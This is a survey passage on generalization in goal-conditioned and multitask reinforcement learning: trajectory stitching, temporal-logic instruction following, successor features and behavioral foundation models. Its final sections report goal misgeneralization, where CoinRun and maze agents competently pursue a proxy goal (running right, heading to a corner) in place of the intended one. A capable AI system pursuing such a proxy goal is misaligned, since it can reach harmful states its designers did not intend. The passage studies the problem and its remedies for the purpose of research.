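Adding an objective that predicts within single trajectories raised the average success rate over five stitching tasks with coordinate inputs from 21% for plain imitation to 33%. The best standard offline reinforcement learning method also averaged 21%. A version that learned its representation by temporal differences did about as well as the single-trajectory version, at 32%. Lawson and colleagues suggest that training within single trajectories can still connect different trajectories because they all share one encoder. For each task, they reported the best result from four weights for the extra objective, which slightly inflates the results of both versions relative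 to plain imitation. With image inputs, the gain in the mazes almost disappeared, at 68% against 67% in the medium maze and 26% against 24% in the large one.

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, return to the idea of adding the missing pairs, but they generate the goals instead of looking them up in clusters. Their model M takes a state and an action and produces a possible future state, at a random distance in time. It satisfies

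M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[M(· | s′, a′)].

The generated state is the next state s′ with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state the model generates from s′ and the next action a′. This is temporal-difference learning applied to whole states instead of values. Because the model's prediction for s depends on its prediction for s′, a generated future can switch to a different trajectory many times. A policy then trains by ordinary imitation, with half of its goals from the recordings and half from the model.

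In practice, training takes a′ from the recording. This would fail in the five-state example, because the action recorded after the step from 2 to 3 is always up, which leads only to 5. The method therefore needs trajectories that share both a state and an action before they diverge. Such overlap is common in a corridor that many trajectories pass through.

| OGBench stitching tasks | Imitation | Imitation with generated goals | Best existing offline method |
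|---|---|---|---|
| Point in four mazes | 31% | 79% | 58% |
| Four-legged robot with images, two mazes | 29% | 56% | 69% |
| Robot arm, three tasks | 13% | 52% | 29% |

In the point mazes, cluster-based augmentation reached 50% success. A model trained only on futures from the same trajectory reached 37%, so extra goals alone gave little benefit, and most of the improvement came from the connections between trajectories. The gain over plain imitation was largest in the large maze, where success rose from 26% to 97%, while in the giant maze it rose from 0% to 54%. For the robot arm, each training trajectory contained one simple action, such as moving a single cube or pressing a button, and the tests required several in a row. Plain imitation averaged 44% when trained on the original, longer recordings, and the policy trained with generated goals scored higher.

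HIQL, a hierarchical method in which one policy chooses intermediate goals and another pursues them, had the best result in the image mazes. Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026), in *MSPR*, also found that HIQL came first on each of five stitching tasks, averaging 87% on the three with coordinates and 57% on the two with images. Their own system also learns predictive representations, but uses them for temporal-difference learning instead of imitation. It had the best averages among methods without a hierarchy, at 61% with coordinates and 49% with images. The image comparison somewhat favors their system, which received three video frames at a time while the other methods received one.

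Averages from different papers are hard to compare. HIQL's 87% comes from three medium-sized mazes, while it averaged 30% in Lawson and colleagues' four point mazes, which include the giant one. CRL's results also varied widely. It stitched well in the block world, tied with generated goals at 56% in the image mazes, and averaged only 4% in the point mazes. Part of the reason may be its training objective, which pushes apart the representations of states that do not occur in the same trajectory. In a fixed dataset of short trips, the start and goal of a long trip never occur together, so the objective pushes them apart too. An agent that collects its own data can eventually visit both in one episode.

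### Nearby goals and distant goals

The OGBench mazes also test horizon generalization, the ability to reach distant goals after training only on nearby ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) relates this ability to planning invariance. A policy is planning invariant if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the best route there.

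Suppose such a policy can reliably reach any goal within four cells. When the goal is eight cells away, the policy acts as if its goal were the waypoint four cells along the route. Once it reaches the waypoint, the original goal is within range. The policy can therefore cover eight cells, and the same argument extends its range to 16, then 32, and so on. This argument requires the invariance to hold exactly. In a trained network it holds only approximately, and one wrong turn can be enough to miss the goal.

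Lawson and colleagues use predictive representations that give the goal and the waypoint similar vectors, aiming for approximate invariance. They placed test goals at increasing distances along the route to each final goal. Every method's success declined once the distance exceeded the four cells covered by the training trajectories, but it declined most slowly with predictive representations. In a giant maze, where the longest trips require about eight joins, no method reached the most distant goals. The representations therefore extended the policy's range to a limited extent, whereas exact invariance would imply no limit.

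Another way to encourage the property is to build the critic from a quasimetric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ between the trip out and the trip back. The distance from start to goal then can't exceed the distance through any waypoint, which connects the estimates for long trips to those for short ones. In Few-to-Many, however, a quasimetric version of CRL learned more slowly and generalized less well than the ordinary version. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that it offered no advantage there because, in their grid, the trip back always takes as many steps as the trip out.

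### Goals outside the training region

In all these mazes, the recordings cover the places where the test goals lie. A harder test is to set a goal in a place that no recording reached. Schaul and colleagues came close to this by testing goals in a fourth room that had contained no training goals, but their network had already been trained on that room's locations as states.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, first tested methods on a task of moving a point across a plane to a goal. Most training goals lay on the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10, while the test goals lay all around that circle and another with a radius of 20. Moving straight toward the goal solves every case. Plain imitation learned a good approximation of this rule from clean expert recordings but not from noisy ones. CQL, whose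 pessimistic value estimates discourage actions absent from the data, stayed in the upper half of the plane when trained on clean expert data, and generalized reasonably well only with a large dataset that covered more of the plane. Weighted imitation, which counts better actions more heavily, did well with every dataset.

They then built 26 tasks with simulated robot arms and hands, 17 of which had object positions or goals outside the training region. In one group, all the recordings pushed an object around the right side of a table, and the tests also placed the object or the goal on the left. Their own method, GOAT, multiplies the imitation loss of each example by

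w = u(s, g) × exp(β A(s, a, g)) × 1[A(s, a, g) ≥ c].

A is the advantage of the recorded action, and β sets how strongly the advantage counts. The last factor discards actions whose advantage is below a threshold c. The factor u is larger for state-goal pairs on which several value networks give different estimates, usually because the pair is uncommon or the goal is distant.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Tasks outside the training region | Share of success retained |
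|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT, best version | 91% | 71% | 78% |
| WGCSL (earlier weighted imitation) | 88% | 62% | 70% |
| CQL with hindsight relabeling | 69% | 47% | 68% |
| Goal-conditioned supervised learning | 62% | 29% | 46% |

Weighted imitation clearly had the highest success rates outside the training region. Yang and colleagues infer that pessimism restrains generalization, but the last column gives only limited support for this. CQL retained about the same share of its success as the earlier weighted method did, and much of CQL's deficit was already present on familiar tasks. For example, CQL mostly failed at sliding a puck or moving the fingers of a hand, on both familiar and new goals. The better evidence comes from lifting an object, where CQL's success rate fell from 100% with low goals to 45% with high ones, while the earlier weighted method's fell from 99% to 67%.

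Unweighted imitation did much worse than CQL, so imitation alone does not explain GOAT's better results. When Yang and colleagues added GOAT's components one at a time, weighting by advantage contributed the most, an increase of 24 percentage points outside the training region. These weights come from value functions learned by temporal differences. GOAT therefore uses temporal-difference learning to select which recorded actions to copy, and supervised learning to extend them to new goals.

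Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy's return can fall short of an expert's. One term in the bound measures the difference between the training and test distributions of states and goals. They show that an even spread of training examples minimizes this term in the worst case, which motivates the factor u. However, reweighting cannot add goals that are missing from the data. If the test goals lie entirely outside the training region, the difference takes its maximum value, and the bound becomes larger than any possible shortfall. Success then depends on the structure of the task and what the network happens to learn about it. For example, pushing an object left resembles pushing it right, so a network that learns how the action depends on the direction of the goal can generalize from one to the other. A maze with unfamiliar walls lacks this kind of similarity to the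 training data.

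## Multitask agents given a new formula or a new reward function

A goal state specifies only where an agent should end up. Logical formulas and reward functions can also express instructions such as "reach the blue zone, then the green one, and stay out of the yellow one until then", and trade-offs such as risking two collisions for an extra apple. They allow so many different tasks that training can cover only a tiny share of them, so nearly every task at test time is new. The agents in this section have to act on these new tasks zero-shot, meaning without further training.

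### Goals built from familiar predicates

DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D environment that automatically generates worlds and multiplayer games, was an early large-scale attempt at this. Each goal is a Boolean combination of predicates, which are simple statements about the world that are either true or false. For example, a player might have to either hold a yellow sphere or stand near a black cube out of an opponent's sight. Combining a short list of predicates with "and", "or" and "not" yields an enormous number of goals.

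In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained several generations of agents with deep reinforcement learning, and each later generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The researchers judged the agents by percentiles of their scores on tasks held out of training, since low percentiles reveal complete failures that a good average could hide. The final agents could handle a wide range of the held-out tasks. They failed completely on only a small percentage, and the researchers describe those tasks as impossible for humans.

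These scores measure success, not whether the agent responds to every part of its goal. An agent that ignored part of its goal could still score well where that part rarely mattered.

### From a formula to a sequence of subgoals

XLand's goals describe a situation at one moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time:

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F p | Eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
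| G p | Always | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | Until | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that |

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". One formula that researchers have used as a test is

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green).

The agent must reach a blue zone without first touching a magenta or yellow one, and must eventually reach a green zone. After reaching blue, it may cross magenta and yellow zones.

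In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the policy the formula itself and tested it on sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks. After every step, the system rewrites the formula so that it contains only what remains to be done (*Jaxolotl*, 2026). For example, when the agent touches blue, the formula above becomes F green. The network still has to learn from experience what the operators mean.

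*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) handles the logic with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks progress. For the formula above, the automaton needs only two working states, plus one for success and one for failure.

| Automaton state | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue | Magenta, yellow |
| After blue | Green | Nothing |

DeepLTL works in four steps:

1. During training, the agent receives random sequences of such reach-and-avoid subgoals. It earns 1 point for completing a sequence and loses 1 for touching something it should avoid. It never receives a formula.
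2. When a user supplies a formula, a standard algorithm converts it into an automaton.
3. A search lists the routes through the automaton that satisfy the formula. If the task never ends, as in "keep visiting blue and green", the route ends in a loop.
4. A value network estimates how promising each route is from the agent's current position. The policy follows the best one until the automaton changes state, and then the system chooses again.

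A formula can therefore be new to the system even though the policy has practiced every subgoal in it. The agent also can't infer the subgoals from its observations, because DeepLTL draws them at random, and the layout is also random in two of its three test environments.

### Longer and more complex formulas

Most of the tests use two environments. LetterWorld is a 7×7 grid with 12 different letters, each in two random places. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot uses distance sensors to steer between randomly placed zones of four colors. Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, which trains a policy to reach one zone or letter at a time and plans a path through the automaton. On the formula with blue and green, DeepLTL succeeded in 90% of episodes, LTL2Action in 69% and GCRL-LTL in 87%.

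DeepLTL's training sequences in LetterWorld had at most three subgoals, but the agent could follow much longer ones:

| Task in LetterWorld | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 12 letters in order | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Reach 6 letters in order, avoiding a different letter before each | 13% | 62% | 95% |

It also succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82% of the time on the much simpler request to avoid five letters until reaching a sixth, and then reach a seventh. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that difficulty depends mainly on the environment and not on the size of the formula. Another possible explanation is that the training subgoals in LetterWorld never had more than three things to avoid. The agent had therefore never practiced avoiding five, while every step of the larger formula may have been within the range it had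 practiced.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) goes further in making new tasks look familiar to the policy. Its policy, GenZ-LTL, receives only the current subgoal, and in ZoneEnv it doesn't receive the colors. The robot has a separate set of distance readings for each color, and the policy gets the readings for the color to reach and the shortest distance in each direction to anything the robot should avoid. "Reach blue, avoid yellow" and "reach green, avoid magenta" then produce the same input if the zones are in corresponding places. This works only if the sensors for all the colors are equivalent.

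On four ZoneEnv formulas with longer sequences than DeepLTL had trained on, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time and DeepLTL 87%. The gap was wider in LetterWorld, at 95% against 76%. DeepLTL did worse in these tests than in its original ones, even on the same formulas. On F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d, for instance, its success rate was 87% instead of 100%. Some of the difference may be due to how actions were chosen. Guo and colleagues always used the policy's average or most likely action in these tests, while Jackermeier and Abate sampled actions from the policy's output in the original ones.

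GenZ-LTL also treats anything to be avoided as a hard constraint during training, whereas DeepLTL only subtracts a point for touching it. Guo and colleagues tested both on repeatedly visiting blue and green zones without touching yellow or magenta, in episodes ten times as long as those in training. DeepLTL touched yellow or magenta in 39% of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 7%.

### When parts of a task conflict

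Some formulas can be satisfied in several ways, and the obvious way may break another part of the request. Jackermeier and Abate built a ZoneEnv layout for the formula

¬blue U (green ∨ yellow) ∧ F magenta.

The agent may go to either green or yellow first, but in this layout it is likely to touch blue on the way to green. GCRL-LTL ignored the ban on blue when planning its path, chose green, and succeeded in only 9.2% of episodes. LTL2Action succeeded in 50.2% and DeepLTL in 79.6%. DeepLTL usually chose yellow because its value network estimates the chance of completing a whole route while avoiding everything forbidden along the way.

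Completing an early subgoal can also make a later one impossible. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones vanish once the agent enters a purple one. GenZ-LTL's success rates were between 49% and 65% on three tasks designed to require foresight, compared with at least 92% on the other five tasks in the same environment. Working on one subgoal at a time had helped it handle unfamiliar sequences, but it left the policy with no information about which zones it would need later.

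The paper's own system, StructLTL, receives the whole sequence of subgoals and uses attention to let later ones influence how the agent pursues the current one. It succeeded in 92% to 94% of episodes on the three tasks, compared with 78% to 89% for DeepLTL.

In other cases, the agent chooses a subgoal that was never possible. Guo and colleagues used the formula

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta)

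in a world where blue and green zones do not overlap. They placed blue and green closer to the agent than magenta, and the value networks usually favored the impossible combination. The earlier systems tended to get stuck there. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit, based on the longest time that any subgoal took at the end of training, and then switches to an alternative. This helps only if there is an alternative. When none remains, the system reports failure, even though a different choice earlier in the episode might have worked.

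A contradiction within the formula is easier to detect. No behavior satisfies F blue ∧ G ¬blue, so a search of the automaton finds no successful route, even before the agent moves. The automaton contains no information about physical obstacles unless someone supplies it. Jackermeier and colleagues supply some of it by assuming that the system knows which combinations of statements can be true.

### New combinations and new predicates

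In Jackermeier and colleagues' warehouse environment, an agent carries crates and vases between regions, so several statements can be true at once. They trained agents on subgoals that combined at most two statements and tested them on six tasks that required new combinations of three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes, depending on the task. A simplified GenZ-LTL, without its special treatment of sensor readings, succeeded in 45% to 77%. DeepLTL reached 70% to 78% on three tasks but only 4% to 12% on the other three.

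The difference lies in how the systems represent a subgoal. Suppose that an agent has to make a true while c stays false, and that b and d do not matter. DeepLTL receives a list of all the acceptable situations:

{a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}.

StructLTL instead receives the short formula a ∧ ¬c and represents it by combining the representations of a and c. It can therefore represent a new combination using parts it has already trained.

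All of these systems depend on a labeling function that reports which statements are true in each state. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) presents a method that learns this function along with the policy, and notes that researchers have rarely attempted this more realistic version of the problem. A policy must also have learned every statement in its vocabulary. When Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of colored regions from 8 to 20 in a third environment, success rates generally fell and varied more between training runs. They explain that a policy that has not learned to reach one region will fail every task that includes it.

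Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, note that most tests with logical tasks recombine predicates that the agent has already practiced. They study tasks whose predicates change in a regular way. In one example, a robot arm moves a tower of eight blocks from one place to another, and each block requires different positions. Instead of one policy for all the blocks, their method learns how to turn the policy for one block into the policy for the next:

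θᵢ₊₁ = κₘ ⊙ θᵢᵐ + … + κ₁ ⊙ θᵢ + κ₀.

Here θᵢ contains the weights of the policy network for block i, the method learns the coefficients κ, and ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry. After training on the first four blocks, the robot also moved the remaining four. The method can thus extrapolate, but it requires tasks that form a series. Subramanian and colleagues also describe a navigation task in which a small shift in the starting point forces the agent to take a different route around an obstacle. The policies for this task do not form one regular series, so the method has to divide the tasks into groups.

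### Rewards as weights on features

A reward function can express degrees of preference that a formula cannot. Successor features make it possible to evaluate an existing policy under a new reward without running it again. The method assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable features φ, such as the number of apples collected and the number of collisions:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂.

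The weights w are the specification. Under a policy π, the expected discounted return is

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀·w + γ φ₁·w + γ² φ₂·w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w,

where the subscripts on φ now count time steps. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the expectation. What remains, ψ, is the expected discounted total of each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward.

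Suppose an agent has learned two policies, a fast one and a careful one, and must go left or right. The table lists the expected totals for each choice and the resulting values under three rewards.

| Policy and first action | Apples | Collisions | Value for w = (1, 0) | Value for w = (1, −1) | Value for w = (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, left | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | −7 |
| Fast, right | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
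| Careful, left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful, right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If there is no penalty for collisions, the agent should go left and continue with the fast policy. If the penalty is 1 point per collision, it should go right with the fast policy, and if it is 3 points, it should go right with the careful one. Calculating each choice takes only a few multiplications.

Generalized policy improvement applies this rule at every step, choosing the action

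argmax over a of [max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w],

where i runs over the stored policies. The agent may switch between policies as often as it likes. If the values are exact, the result is at least as good as the best stored policy for the new reward. Committing to that policy would already achieve its value, and a fresh choice at each step can only improve on it.

The result can still be far from optimal. With w = (0, 1), the agent should collide as often as possible. The rule selects the fast policy and a left turn, for an expected 5 collisions. An agent that crashed on purpose might reach 50, but neither stored policy does this, so ψ contains no information about how to do it.

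### One policy for every reward

A behavioral foundation model replaces the short list of policies with a continuous family π_z, indexed by a vector z. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it as an agent that trains on recorded transitions without rewards and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) traces the idea from successor features to forward-backward representations, which also learn the features.

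These representations start from the successor measure, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines for a policy π. When there are finitely many states, it is

M(s, a, x) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = x | s₀ = s, a₀ = a),

the expected discounted number of visits to state x after action a in state s. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of an action is the sum of these visits times their rewards:

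Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) r(x).

M has an entry for every combination of state, action and future state, far too many to store. The model therefore approximates it with two networks, a forward network F and a backward network B:

M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the share of the training data that comes from state x. Both networks output short vectors. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

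Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, with z_r = Σₓ ρ(x) B(x) r(x).

To handle a new reward function, a user evaluates it on a sample of recorded states, multiplies each reward by B, and takes the average. The policy receives the resulting vector, z_r, as its specification.

Temporal-difference learning trains the predicted visits from one state to equal the current visit plus the discounted visits predicted from the next state. At the same time, the policy π_z learns to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z) · z for many vectors z. When z = z_r, this product is the estimated value under the user's reward.

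### Rewards that the features cannot express

A short vector cannot capture every reward function. With successor features, a model usually chooses the weights by least squares, so that φ · w is as close as possible to the requested reward r on average over the data:

w* = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ r].

Any reward can then be written as r = φ · w* + e, where the remainder e is uncorrelated with the features in the sense that E[φ e] = 0. The agent acts only on φ · w*, the projection of r onto the features, so two rewards that differ only in e produce identical behavior.

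Suppose an agent has two features, one for being in the kitchen and one for being in either the bedroom or the garage. The recorded data contain the bedroom and the garage equally often.

| Room | Features | Requested reward per step | Reward that the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bedroom | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Garage | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent goes to the kitchen and stays there, although it would earn more of the requested reward in the bedroom. This can happen even when its policy is optimal for the projected reward.

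The projection also depends on how often the recorded agent visited each room, so the same request can produce different behavior. If the recordings contained the bedroom nine times as often as the garage, the projected reward for both would be 0.9. The agent would then leave the kitchen for whichever of the two rooms was closer, and might stay in the garage, where it would receive a reward of 0.

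If the projected reward is within ε of the requested one in every state, the optimal policy for the projection loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in discounted return, because using the projected reward changes any policy's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 10, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 50. But least squares minimizes the average squared error, so the error can still be large in states that are rare in the data. A user can check the fit on recorded states before the agent acts, but not on states missing from the recordings. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) looks for alternatives to least squares for choosing the weights.

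### Zero-shot results with new rewards

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compares several methods on simulated robots that received their reward functions only after training. One baseline took its features from an untrained network with random weights. Forward-backward representations (FB) and PSM both learn successor measures, while the paper's own method, RLDP, learns features by predicting future states. Each method used vectors of 512 numbers. The maximum return on these tasks is 1,000.

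| Task | Random features | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk backward | 273 | 630 | 818 | 822 |
| Run backward | 60 | 142 | 159 | 171 |

Learned features clearly beat random ones, as the theory suggests, because the features determine which rewards the agent can distinguish. Still, 512 random features reached a third of the best result on walking backward, so they apparently capture a useful part of the reward. The differences between PSM and RLDP are well within the variation across the four training runs. The low scores for running may come from poor features, a lack of fast backward movement in the data, or the difficulty of the task. Training a policy directly on the running reward with the same data would help separate these explanations.

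Researchers have also trained such models for humanoid bodies. *OMG* (2026) describes Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero as forward-backward policies that a user can prompt to track a motion or reach a pose, without separate training for each. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced Meta Motivo, tested many individual poses and found very uneven results, so a policy may be unable to reach a pose even if the pose is easy to specify. On a handstand, one of the compared methods scored 0.67 out of 1, and all the others scored 0.01 or less.

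### A world model inside a general agent

An exact successor measure contains a model of how the environment works. In a finite environment, it satisfies

M(s, a, x) = 1[x = s] + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, x),

where M(s′, x) is the expected number of visits to x from s′ under the policy. Anyone who knows M and the policy can solve these equations for the transition probabilities P. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is not peculiar to successor measures. Any agent that can handle a wide enough range of new goals must have learned such a model, whatever its design. Their theorem assumes the following:

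- **The environment** has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- **The agent** observes the full state and always takes the same action for the same history and goal.
- **The goals** are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "eventually reach s, then take action a", and alternatives joined by "or".
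- **Competence** means that, for every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.

Then the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Worst-case failure rate δ | n = 51 | n = 5,001 |
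|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.032 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long sequences must therefore contain an accurate model.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose that action a in state s leads to s′ with an unknown probability P. The agent has to return to s and take the action n times, and it may choose between two ways to succeed:

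- the action leads to s′ at most r times, or
- the action leads to s′ more than r times.

The agent cannot influence the outcomes, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative. Richens and colleagues construct the goals so that the agent's actions reveal its choice. They then raise r from 0 to find the value at which the agent switches from the second alternative to the first.

With n = 10 and P = 0.3, the probabilities are as follows.

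| r | At most r | More than r | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most |

An optimal agent switches at r = 3, which suggests that P is around 3/10. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two alternatives are nearly equally good. If δ is 0.4, the agent must achieve at least 60% of the best success rate. The worse alternative meets this standard at r = 2, where 0.38/0.62 is about 0.61, but not at r = 1 or r = 3. The switch must therefore come at 2 or 3, so the estimate is still fairly close. With larger n, the possible switching points cover a smaller share of the range, and the estimate becomes more precise.

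The method needs only the agent's answers to questions of this kind, not access to its network. The agent also need not be competent at every possible goal, since the proof uses only n composite goals for each transition it estimates.

Longer goals are needed to infer transition probabilities from an agent's policy. An agent that only has to reach a goal with its next action needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

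They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the 1/√n rate that the theorem gives for the worst case. It is therefore possible to recover a good model from an agent that is competent on average, at least in a small environment.

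### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns the information in the policy, not how the agent makes decisions. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy it without simulating anything. So Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan or knows it in any deeper sense.

The recovered model may also be poor for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the recovered estimate may be off by about 0.0006, more than half the true value, even for an optimal agent with n = 5,001. An agent can therefore meet the competence requirement without learning much about a rare event such as an unusual accident.

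The premise is a much stronger condition than a high success rate in experiments. DeepLTL's 98% success rate is an average over random sequences, while δ is the worst case over all goals up to a given length. GenZ-LTL's failures when purple zones removed green ones show that an agent can follow very long sequences and still lack foresight in particular situations. Richens and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to agents that follow temporal-logic formulas, which could reveal such gaps in what the agents have learned.

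The proof does not cover partially observed environments, such as a building seen through a robot's camera. It also covers only new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge. Suppose that two quantities always change in the same step and that one causes the other. An agent that can predict how they change together can achieve every goal optimally without knowing which is the cause. But if someone intervenes on one of them, the agent cannot tell from its model what will happen to the other.

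## CoinRun and the mazes, where two goals coincide in training

Only the training reward and the objects on the screen convey the task to the agents in this section, which receive no target return, goal state or formula as input. Like the robot that could follow either the words or the table, an agent can learn either of two goals that earn the same reward in every training level. The difference shows only in a level where the two goals lead to different places.

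### Keeping the skill but not the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent might dodge every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. The paper contrasts this with a loss of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible and might get stuck at the first obstacle. Goal misgeneralization can do more harm, because a capable agent can reach bad states that an incompetent one would rarely find.

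Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. The probability p_agt(τ) is an average over agents that pursue different reward functions, and p_dev(τ) is an average over fixed rules that need not aim at anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted paths in a small grid. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the definition correctly classified them as goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the values were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the video games Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

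*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Without this condition, an agent that could not reach a moved coin would count as having the wrong goal.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles because the training levels varied, but in all of those levels, reaching the coin also meant reaching the end.

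Because the coin was always next to a wall, "go to the end" could mean either reaching the wall or moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. However, its value network gave the highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had thus produced two substitutes for the intended goal, and the policy did not follow the one that the value estimates favored.

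When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger percentages reduced misses further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of each level later collected them anywhere in a level.

### How many coins a blind policy collects

An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the success rate in the moved-coin test is easy to misread. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a scripted baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The baseline could not see the screen, so most of the standard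 agent's success could be achieved without using the coin's position.

With so many levels, the remaining gap of 3.6 percentage points is not sampling error. But the trained agent avoids monsters and lava that kill the baseline, so it passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the whole gap.

A cleaner control is to hide the coin from the same trained agent. Shah and colleagues did this and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. Some agents may therefore be slightly drawn to the coin.

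Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no reward in the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm compares training images with unlabeled images from 50 new levels and produces two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looks at an example of each and picks one, and the agent then trains in the new levels on that reward. The agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels with this method, and in 65.4% when it instead pursued the average of the two rewards, which requires no human choice. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, though Armstrong and colleagues present the method as a solution.

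### Cheese, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in a maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they placed it at random, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region around the corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but until the region was quite large they still relied partly on location, even though the cheese was not always in the corner during training.

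A network may represent the intended goal even when that goal doesn't control the agent's movements. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies parts of a network that track the cheese. Replacing the activity there with activity recorded when the cheese was somewhere else could steer the mouse. But when the substituted activity corresponded to cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training.

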